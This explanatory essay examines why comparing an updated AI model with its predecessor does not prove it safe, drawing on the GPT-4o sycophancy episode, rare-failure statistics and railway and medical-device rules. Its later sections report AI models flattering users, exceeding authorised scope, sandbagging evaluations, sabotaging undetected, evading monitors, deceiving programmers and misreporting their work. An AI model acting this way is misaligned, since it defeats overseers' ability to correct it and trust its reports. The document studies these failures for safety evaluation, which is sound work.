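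## Why a better average does not show that a model is safer

Even if graders miss nothing, a win in the live comparison shows that the candidate is at least as safe as the champion only if the measure gets worse when harm increases, gives severe harms more weight than trivial ones, and doesn't let one group's gains hide another's losses. The harm also has to be common enough to occur during the test.

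### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI had tested the update offline on mathematics, coding and conversation, and had run safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Staff who specialise in model behaviour had also talked to the model at length, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. The offline results were generally good, and the users in the A/B test seemed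 to like the model.

The New York Times report *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to the report, engineers made many versions of the update and chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, the version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily.

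Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI knew some of its experts had doubts and released the model because of favourable results from users.

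Complaints began immediately. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI chose it partly because going back to an older one would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### Why the ratings pointed the wrong way

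OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the update. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI then used the same kind of rating to judge the updated model in the A/B test. If training teaches a model to win approval by flattery, the flattery will look like an improvement in a test that measures approval.

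Suppose 1,000 users describe a plan to spend their savings on a hopeless business. The champion points out the problems, and 600 users rate its answer favourably. The candidate praises the plan, and 800 rate its answer favourably. The candidate's approval rate is 20 percentage points higher, although its advice is worse. Ratings from more users would make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion that the candidate is better.

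Frequent use is also a doubtful measure of benefit. In a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because people who were already lonely may have used ChatGPT more. Even so, a company can't assume users are better off because they come back more often.

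The A/B test may still have correctly measured what most users preferred in the short term. The complaints came from vocal users, who may not have been typical. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, raises the possibility that the update was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy being called brilliant at first, but after a month find it tiresome or come to believe it.

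The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases are evidence of how much harm a flattering chatbot might do, but not of what HH did, because HH was the default for only about three days and most of the cases probably involved other versions.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only a proxy measure or an expert's judgement. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before release, and publish the known limitations of even minor updates.

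By August, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy in live traffic. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the results from its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The main GPT-5 model did nearly three times better than the latest GPT-4o on a fixed set of test conversations. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These tests are better evidence on this kind of harm than the April test because they measured the harm directly instead of users' approval. An October update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

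A safer candidate can lose a comparison based on how often people return. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### When minor errors fall and severe ones rise

A company that counts errors directly does not rely on users' approval, but it has to decide how much each error matters. Suppose two versions of a customer service assistant each handle 100,000 cases. A minor error might be giving the wrong opening hours, and a severe one might be giving a customer's address to a stranger.

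| | Champion | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor errors** | 5,000 | 4,400 |
| **Severe errors** | 1 | 3 |
| **All errors** | 5,001 | 4,403 |

The candidate makes 12% fewer errors, a difference far too large to be due to chance. If a severe error does as much harm as *w* minor ones, the total harm is

champion: 5,000 + *w*

candidate: 4,400 + 3*w*

The candidate does more harm if 2*w* is greater than 600, meaning that one severe error is worse than 300 minor ones. There is no agreed value for *w*, but a company that reports only the total has in effect set it to 1.

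Even people who agree on the weight can't be confident about the result, because it depends on four severe errors in 200,000 cases. If the two models were equally likely to make such errors, the candidate would make at least three of the four 31% of the time. If the candidate's true rate were three times the champion's, it would still make as few severe errors as the champion, or fewer, in about 22% of tests this size. The company would need about 620,000 cases per model to detect a rise from 1 to 3 severe errors per 100,000 cases with 80% power and a one-sided significance level of 5%.

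It therefore helps to report severe errors separately and give them their own guardrail. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, publishes separate crash rates for any injury, for airbag deployment, and for serious injury or death. A single total would mostly reflect minor damage. In 41% of its reported crashes (excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), the collision changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

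### Groups that lose when the average improves

The overall change is a weighted average of the changes in each group:

overall change = Σ (group's share of cases × change in that group)

Suppose the assistant's error rate falls from 5% to 4% for the 95% of customers who write in English, and rises from 5% to 12% for everyone else. The overall rate falls from 5% to 4.4% (0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 12%). A company that looked only at the overall rate would promote the new model, even though it fails customers who don't write in English more than twice as often as the old one.

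A system can perform better on average and still perform worse in some places, as a comparison of driverless cars with human drivers shows. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, studied about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports an overall crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin.

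The Austin sample was relatively small, so the 4% could easily be due to chance. Waymo's later figures, which cover 21 million miles in Austin up to June 2026, show 84% fewer crashes with injuries there than the human benchmark. This doesn't prove the older figure wrong, because the institute used a different measure and Waymo's software and service had time to change. But the 68% would have been little help to anyone deciding in the meantime whether to expand the service in Austin.

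Checking each group takes much more data than checking the average. If a group makes up 2% of traffic, a company needs 50 times as much traffic to measure the change in that group as precisely as the change for everyone. The test of the complaints assistant, which needed 27,000 cases per model, would need 1.35 million per model for a group of that size. Checking many groups also produces false alarms, just as testing many challengers does, so the company needs new cases to retest any group for which the results seem to have got worse.

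A company's user records don't identify some groups. In the GPT-4o case, the people most at risk may have been those prone to delusional thinking, who could make up 5% to 15% of the population, according to studies that Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention. To identify these users, a company has to look for signs in their conversations, and in spring 2025 OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for distress or self-harm.

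It later found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. At that rate, an A/B test with 100,000 users per model would include about 70 such people in each group. If the candidate raised the number to 105, McNemar's formula, which also works approximately for two separate counts of rare events, would give 35² / 175 = 7, and an increase that large is unlikely to be due to chance. A test of this size could therefore have detected the effect if someone had counted these cases. User ratings would not have revealed it, because even if all 35 additional people had rated the model unfavourably, its approval rate would have fallen by only 0.035 percentage points.

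### What it means to find no failures

Many dangerous failures are much rarer than that, and a test may well record none. Suppose a failure has probability *p* in each case, and the cases are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in *n* cases is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is about 5% when *np* is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a test of *n* cases would therefore find at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: if no failures occur in *n* cases, we can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 3/*n*.

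Suppose a candidate handles 100,000 requests without revealing anyone's address. Its true leak rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. For a service that receives a million requests a day, that would mean 30 leaks a day after release.

If a failure occurs once in 10 million cases, the chance of it appearing at least once in a test of 1 million cases is 1 − e^(−0.1), or just under 10%. But a service that handles a billion requests a day would have about 100 of these failures daily.

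Comparing two models is harder still. Let λ₁ be the champion's failure rate and λ₂ the candidate's. For rare events, the number of cases needed per model is about

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₂ − λ₁)²

using the same error rate and power as before. For a doubling from 1 to 2 per million, this is

*n* = 6.18 × 0.000003 / 0.000001² ≈ 18.5 million

| Champion's failure rate | Failure-free cases needed to show a rate no higher than this | Cases per model needed to detect a doubling |
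|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 18,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.85 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 18.5 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 185 million |

Running both models on the same requests helps only if they tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose one request in a million makes both models fail, and another one in a million makes only the candidate fail. Whenever just one model fails, it is then the candidate. Five such failures in a row would be convincing, since equally good models would produce that result only 1 time in 32, and about 6.7 million requests would give an 80% chance of finding five. If the two models fail on different requests, running them on the same ones barely reduces the number of requests needed. In either case, someone has to recognise each failure.

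### RAND's estimates for driverless cars

Engineers who test driverless cars face the same arithmetic. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse would take

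3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If one person died during the test, the distance required would rise to about 435 million miles.

These figures only establish that the cars are no worse than human drivers. If the cars' death rate were really 20% lower, showing this with 80% power would take more than 11 billion miles. Showing a 5% reduction would take 215 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% reduction in injuries.

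Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as known exactly, which reduces the number of miles needed. A company comparing two versions of its own software has to measure both rates. If the champion had the human death rate and the candidate were 20% safer, each would have to drive about 25 billion miles to show the difference.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 expected at the human benchmark rate. A difference this large is convincing even though such crashes are rare. But the next software update will be compared with the current version, not with human drivers. If an update doubled the rate from 3 to 6 crashes over that distance, detecting the increase would take about 1.7 billion miles on each version, over six times as far as the whole fleet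 has driven so far.

### Testing where harm is more likely

Developers can reduce the number of conversations they need by concentrating on the cases where they expect harm. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 1 conversation per million, and 90% of these failures occur in the 1% of conversations that mention a medicine. Within that 1%, the failure rate is 90 per million. Detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 206,000 of these conversations per model, instead of 18.5 million conversations drawn from all traffic. To estimate the overall rate, developers multiply each group's failure rate by its share of traffic and add the results.

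This works only if the developer knows which kinds of conversation to check, and if the candidate fails in the same kinds as the champion. The candidate might start giving dangerous advice in conversations about sport or dieting that never mention a medicine. The developer could also check 100,000 of the other conversations, but finding no failures would show only that the failure rate there is below about 3 in 100,000, which is 30 times the chatbot's original failure rate.

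A company could also estimate the rate of severe harms from the rate of milder, more common ones. If one injury crash in 18 is serious, it could count injury crashes and divide by 18. But an update can change the ratio. In the customer service example, minor errors fell by 12% while severe ones tripled. The ratio can also change for the better. Roughly 1 in 60 of Waymo's injury crashes is serious, compared with about 1 in 18 in the human benchmark. Waymo's ratio is imprecise because it is based on only three serious crashes, but applying the human ratio would have given an estimate of about 10.

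### Extrapolating from near-failures

Language models allow a different kind of extrapolation, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. A model might refuse a request for a poison recipe 9,999 times in 10,000 and comply once. A single test would almost certainly show a refusal, but repeated sampling can reveal the small probability of compliance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the request's *elicitation probability* and use it to predict failures that haven't happened yet.

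The method estimates this probability for each request in a test set and ranks the requests from riskiest to safest. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only the riskiest 1/*n* of requests reach. The paper found that *Q*(*n*) tends to follow a regular pattern when *n* is large:

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

Here *C* and *k* are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten riskiest requests. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 requests have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies it by two thirds. The formula then predicts an exponent of about 2.7 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000, or a probability of 0.2%, and 1.8 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000, or about 1.7%. A developer who tested only 1,000 requests and saw no failures could therefore expect some of the first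 100,000 users to send requests with a real chance of causing one.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024. They had another language model write requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their tests of this kind, which included smaller samples, forecasts were that close 72% of the time and underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which used all the requests instead of the riskiest ones and fitted a bell curve to them, underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

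A factor of ten is a wide margin for comparing a champion with a candidate, since it could hide a doubling or even a fivefold increase. The method is more useful for warning that a failure is likely to appear. It assumes that the pattern continues beyond the range the researchers could check, which was at most a thousand times the size of the test set. It also assumes that the test requests come from the same population as the requests after release. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, because attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it.

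### Attackers who have not arrived yet

Past traffic contains the attacks that people thought worth trying on the champion. If the champion can't write working malware, serious criminals will soon stop asking it to, and its logs will contain few such requests. A candidate that can write malware will attract them once they find out. The number of successful attacks per day is

attempts × share the model helps with × share of that help that works

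Suppose the champion receives 20 requests a day for malware and helps with half of them, but its code never works. The candidate helps with only 5%, and half of its code works. The candidate looks ten times safer on the champion's traffic if safety is measured by the share of malware requests a model helps with, but it would produce a working attack every two days. If news of its abilities then raised the number of requests to 2,000 a day, it would produce 50 working attacks a day.

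Like fraudsters, attackers adapt to the model that answers them, so during a shadow deployment nobody is looking for wording that works on the candidate. After release, a person who tries 50 different wordings, each with an independent 5% chance of success, has a 92% chance of getting through at least once. A small A/B test is unlikely to reveal this either, because few attackers will reach the candidate and those who do may not know it is new.

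Developers therefore have to look for such attacks deliberately by *red teaming*, in which people or other models try to make the candidate misbehave. Red teaming can show that an attack works before criminals discover it, but it can't show how many people will attempt the attack after release, so a company can't turn the findings into a rate to add to the average from live traffic. If a red team finds nothing in two weeks, that is also only limited reassurance about a model that thousands of people may attack for months.

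## "No worse than the last model" as a safety argument

A developer who can't put a figure on future attacks or rare failures may argue instead that an update leaves the risk where it was. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The champion was acceptably safe.
2. The candidate is no more dangerous in the ways that matter.
3. People will use the candidate for the same purposes and in the same surroundings.
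4. Therefore the candidate is acceptably safe.

Shadow deployment, A/B tests and replay mainly provide evidence that the candidate is no more dangerous than the champion, but little evidence about whether the champion was safe enough to serve as the standard.

### Relative standards in railways and driving

Safety engineers have long accepted comparisons of this kind. French rules for metros and trams follow the GAMAB principle (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as comparable systems already in service. Suppose an existing metro line has 10 serious injuries per 100 million journeys, 4 from drivers' mistakes and 6 from falls at the platform edge. A driverless line with 1 injury from control faults and 7 from falls over the same number of journeys would pass because its total is 8, even though more passengers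 fall.

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry concluded that the state should license automated driving systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, a standard it called a *positive balance of risks*. This is stricter than GAMAB, since matching human drivers isn't enough.

With a relative standard, regulators don't have to agree on how many deaths a metro may cause, and they can take the figure to beat from accident records. The standard also accounts for the harm of waiting. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of RAND modelled the introduction of driverless cars in the United States. In most of their scenarios, allowing the cars on the road when they were 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Likewise, a developer who holds back a safer candidate because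 it is not ideal leaves users with a more dangerous champion.

European railway law allows a company to justify a change by comparing the changed system with a reference system, but only if the reference has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval. The two systems must also have similar functions and interfaces, and operate under similar conditions. AI developers who use the same kind of argument often can't show that they meet these requirements.

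### Whether the champion was ever shown to be safe

A champion may be in use only because nobody has stopped it. American rules on medical devices show how this can happen. Under the 510(k) procedure, a company can sell many kinds of device after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a committee of the Institute of Medicine objected that the comparisons often led back to devices sold before 1976, when the current regulatory system began. Nobody had systematically assessed whether those devices were safe and effective.

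Years of use can make up for some gaps in the original tests, so a metro line with 30 years of accident records can reasonably serve as a reference. Language models are rarely in use long enough to build up such a record. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to release its successor in October. A fault in Astra that takes months to cause harm would not have shown up before the two models were compared.

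A defender of the relative argument can reply that the choice is usually between two models, and that if the candidate is no more dangerous, replacing the champion does no additional harm, even if the champion was unsafe. That is a good reason to prefer the candidate, but it doesn't establish that the candidate is acceptably safe. If the champion gives dangerous medical advice every day and the candidate does so equally often, the company may still need to withdraw both.

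### Which dangers to compare

Whether a candidate is "no more dangerous" depends on which dangers the developer compares. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. One new test gives a model a difficult or impossible task, which may lead it to go beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI found that Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

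According to the same overview, however, Astra is harder to monitor. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. Astra is therefore better on some measures and worse on others, so the overall verdict depends on how they are weighted.

Even on conduct, an outside test found Astra worse than earlier OpenAI models. According to AI Security Institute findings quoted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), it carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate. It created fake identities to deceive programmers and planted malicious code in public software projects. Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but the institute's Robert Kirk still found the behaviour concerning, partly because the model also attacked targets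 it had described as real. These findings don't contradict OpenAI's, since the set-ups differed, but a developer who had run only one of the two tests would have been too confident in the result.

A new ability is also a problem because the champion has no comparable record. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, such a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If the champion can't do this at all, its rate of successful attacks is zero. A rule that allows the candidate's rate to be 10% higher would then still allow zero attacks, and no feasible test could confirm that the candidate meets that limit.

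The developer can respond by restricting the ability or adding safeguards, then argue that these keep the danger low. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation inside the company and extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of Astra with tools. Such measures may well justify a release, but the developer has to show that the safeguards work, and can't show that by comparing the new model with a champion that never needed them.

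### When the new model gets a different job

An update can increase total harm even if the candidate is safer at every task. Suppose the current programming agent deletes something important once in 100,000 tasks, and the candidate does so once in 200,000. If the company responds by giving the candidate three times as many tasks, deletions rise by half.

The company may also let the better model run commands without an engineer's approval. The model is then released with permissions it didn't have in the comparison. This is a common temptation, because companies usually buy a more capable agent to give it more work.

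The company can release the candidate with the champion's permissions and spending limits, and treat any extension of them as a separate change that needs its own evidence. This works for the conditions the company controls, but customers may still rely on the new model for harder work, and attackers may take more interest in it. Someone therefore has to keep checking after release whether the old conditions still hold.

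### Absolute limits and slow decline

An absolute limit applies however dangerous the previous system was. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes one, called *minimum endogenous mortality*, alongside GAMAB. It starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, about 2 in 10,000 a year among older children, and allows a new technical system to add no more than a twentieth of that:

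0.05 × 0.0002 = 0.00001

A person's annual risk of death from the system must therefore be at most 1 in 100,000. The choice of a twentieth is a matter of judgement, but the limit stays the same even if the previous railway was dangerous.

No comparable figure exists for most harms from language models, and when a harm is rare, a developer often couldn't gather enough data to show that a model met one. Comparisons are easier to carry out, which is a good reason to use them, but not to rely on them alone. A company can require the candidate to meet fixed limits wherever it can justify them, prohibit certain actions outright, and also require that the candidate be no worse than the champion.

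Fixed references also protect against a chain of small declines. Suppose 2.0% of the complaints assistant's customers have to complain again at the start, and the company tests each update against the version before it with a non-inferiority margin of 0.3 percentage points. An update that is really 0.1 points worse has about an even chance of passing at first, and ten such updates would raise the rate to 3.0%. Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*. *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) studied it in medical software. In the paper's simulations, performance regularly deteriorated under simple approval rules, while rules that controlled errors over the whole series of updates limited the decline and still let useful changes through. If the company also compared every update with the original version, the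 third such update would be 0.3 points worse than the original and would have only a 5% chance of passing that test. The company has to keep the original running to make this comparison, and replace it with a new reference only after a deliberate review.

### Comparisons in a safety case

In a safety case, a developer divides the overall claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Suppose the overall claim is that the updated complaints assistant is acceptably safe to answer customers, with permission to read their orders but not to change them. The company might support it as follows:

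| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The service will stay available and return valid answers | Shadow deployment at full load, then a canary release |
| The candidate misstates refund terms no more often than the champion | Replay or shadow deployment, with checked labels |
| No more customers will have to complain again, within the margin | A/B test, or a champion–challenger test with random assignment |
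| Outsiders can't trick the assistant into revealing a customer's details | Red teaming, and checks on which records it can open |
| The candidate has no new ability that makes the old safeguards inadequate | Capability tests |
| The company has identified the ways in which the assistant could cause serious harm | Analysis of hazards |

A backtest can support a claim about errors if the past results don't depend on which model acted. Interleaving is not in this table because it measures only preference. The comparative claim about refund terms also needs an absolute claim alongside it, because the company has to explain why the champion's error rate was tolerable.

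In a hazard analysis, engineers start from a possible harm and work back through the events that could lead to it. For example, the assistant might reveal a stranger's address if two customers have the same name and the database returns the wrong record. If both models use the same database, they will make the same mistake, and a shadow comparison will record it as agreement. An engineer who traces the path from database to answer can find the fault before any customer triggers it.

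Capability tests matter most if the champion's safety case depended on what it couldn't do. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen call this an *inability argument*, meaning that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tries. A more capable update can invalidate this argument even if it behaves no worse than the champion on ordinary requests. Testers then have to try hard to bring out the candidate's abilities, and the evidence that Astra could underperform without detection makes a low score harder to trust.

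### Agreeing on the tests in advance

American medical device rules let a manufacturer decide how an update will be tested before making the update. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. Congress added these plans to the law in December 2022. The FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

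The guidance recommends that a plan describe the intended changes and contain a protocol for making and testing them. The protocol covers data, retraining, performance measures and their acceptance criteria, and how the manufacturer will deliver the update and inform users. The manufacturer also assesses the benefits and risks of each change compared with the unmodified device, and of all the changes together.

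Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from new types of scanner. The acceptance criteria might require the new version to detect at least 90% of strokes in an independent set of scans, to have a detection rate no more than one percentage point below the original version's, and to meet both criteria for each type of scanner. If a retrained version detects 89%, the company can't release it under the plan, even if the version now in hospitals also detects only 89%.

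The law also guards against drift from one product to the next. Another manufacturer that wants to show its device is equivalent to this one must compare it with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan.

These plans suit software with a narrow purpose. The FDA expects the changes to be specific, limited in number and possible to verify, and to keep the device within its intended use. A change from reading brain scans to recommending treatment would need a new application. Developers of general-purpose models often can't list what an update will change, because they discover some of a model's abilities only after training. They could still commit in advance to acceptance criteria, and to a full review if the candidate has an ability the plan didn't cover.

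### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra update in September 2026 because the model failed to meet the company's own standard. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, hours after the Wall Street Journal broke the news. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the company had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and Codex from October.

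Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of how it reported what it had done. Ray adds that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and would go beyond the original request without asking for further directions.

These descriptions say what each test covered and which way the result went, but they don't include scores, sample sizes or a pass mark, so a reader can't judge how much worse the model was or whether chance could explain the difference. It is also unclear whether "the bar" was a fixed limit or the predecessor's score. If the scope evaluation was the one in which GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its target, a single failure would have made the new model score worse.

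That summer, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment thresholds. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set stricter safety and security requirements. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before employees can use it, which matters because a model can cause harm inside the company long before a canary release.

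Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but objects to a private company making it. Some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and a competitor could take advantage of such a delay by releasing its own model. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. OpenAI's decision shows that alignment tests can stop an update despite commercial pressure. But a company can also lower a standard it sets for itself, and outsiders would struggle to notice without published scores and pass marks.

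When OpenAI shelved the update, GPT-6 Astra stayed in use, with the problems that the AI Security Institute had found. OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra while it worked on the failings, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises OpenAI's findings. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI also found that the model was less resistant to jailbreaks, and partly made up for this by adjusting which high-risk requests the model refuses.

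Mowshowitz argues that evaluations become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores mean that developers are losing ground. Suppose testers count 48 failures for each of two models, but detect 80% of the first model's failures and only 60% of its successor's. The first model actually failed 60 times and its successor 80 times, a third more often.

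## What the comparisons cost and who is exposed

Gathering more evidence about an update takes computing power and staff time from developers and delays the release. Users may receive the candidate's mistakes, have their data used in the test or wait longer for a fix.

### Computing power, storage and engineering

An A/B test needs almost no extra computation because each request still goes to only one model. A shadow deployment runs both the champion and the candidate on each copied request. If the gateway copies every request and the two models cost the same per answer, the cost of producing answers doubles. If the candidate costs three times as much per answer as the champion, the total quadruples.

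Copying only a share of requests lowers the daily cost but lengthens the test. If a service receives *R* requests a day and copies a share *s* of them, collecting *N* cases takes

days = *N* / (*R* × *s*)

Suppose the service receives 1 million requests a day, each of the candidate's answers costs 1 cent, and the developer wants to test the candidate on 3 million requests. If the candidate fails on none of them, its failure rate is probably no higher than 1 in 1 million.

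| Share copied | Extra cost per day | Days needed | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10,000 | 3 | $30,000 |
| 20% | $2,000 | 15 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $500 | 60 | $30,000 |
| 1% | $100 | 300 | $30,000 |

The total is the same in every row because it depends only on the number of cases. However, a small share may cost more overall if the company pays for machines that stand partly idle. Three days doesn't cover a whole week, and after 60 days the candidate may be out of date, so 20% is a sensible choice here.

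Storing text is cheap. If a request and its two answers take up 20 kilobytes, a million requests a day fill about 1.8 terabytes in three months. Protecting the stored text is harder because it may contain medical questions or bank details.

Engineers also have to build the system that copies requests and the stand-ins that keep the candidate from charging cards or sending emails. AWS offers a ready-made service for copying requests, but it doesn't work with some set-ups, such as several models sharing one endpoint (the address that receives requests). OpenAI describes the infrastructure for replay as a one-time cost, after which the company can look for more kinds of misbehaviour by running more conversations instead of paying staff to write new tests. Agents cost more to replay because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls and a second language model has to simulate the tools.

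A parallel system can also break down. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* describes AI software that ran alongside a hospital's normal work in 2023. The software stopped for 14 days because its graphics processors were overloaded, and the hospital took 3,610 X-rays in that time. Radiologists still reported on those X-rays, so the failure interrupted only the test.

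### Review and delay

Reviewing disagreements can take little time if most are obviously unimportant. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, AI software disagreed with the original report on 5,289 of 25,104 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed all 5,289 in under five hours, at about three seconds each, and found 47 with something clinically relevant that the report had missed. Chatbot answers take longer to compare, and at two minutes per pair, the same number of disagreements would take 176 hours.

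Testing also delays updates that would make people safer. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a randomised trial with 15,965 hospital patients, in which AI warned some doctors about patients whose heart tracings suggested a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. If the effect were the same elsewhere, a hospital that admitted 1,000 such patients a month would have about seven more deaths for each month it kept the alerts silent. The trial's margin of error extends almost to no benefit, so the true effect could be much smaller. Updating an existing alert would also usually save fewer lives than introducing the first one.

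Developers can weigh the harm from delaying an update against the harm a test might prevent. Suppose the champion gives 10 dangerous answers a day and the developer expects the candidate to give 2. Each day of testing then leads to 8 avoidable dangerous answers, or 56 in a week and 240 in a month. Suppose there is also a 1 in 20 chance that the candidate has a hidden fault, which would cause 3,000 dangerous answers before anyone could roll it back. A shadow deployment that was sure to reveal the fault would prevent 150 dangerous answers on average, so it would be worth running for a week but not for a month. The developer may be able to reduce the harm from waiting by adding a filter to the champion during the test.

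### Who receives the candidate's mistakes

| Method | Extra model runs | Who receives the candidate's output |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | One for each replayed request | No user |
| Shadow deployment | One for each copied request | No user |
| A/B test or champion–challenger test | Almost none | A random group |
| Interleaving | One for each search in the test | Every user in the test, mixed with the champion's results |

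Interleaving exposes everyone who takes part to the candidate's results, but it needs far fewer people than an A/B test. An A/B test with 100,000 users, split equally, shows the candidate's results to 50,000 of them. An interleaving test with one fiftieth of the traffic would involve 2,000 users, and about half of the results they saw would come from the candidate.

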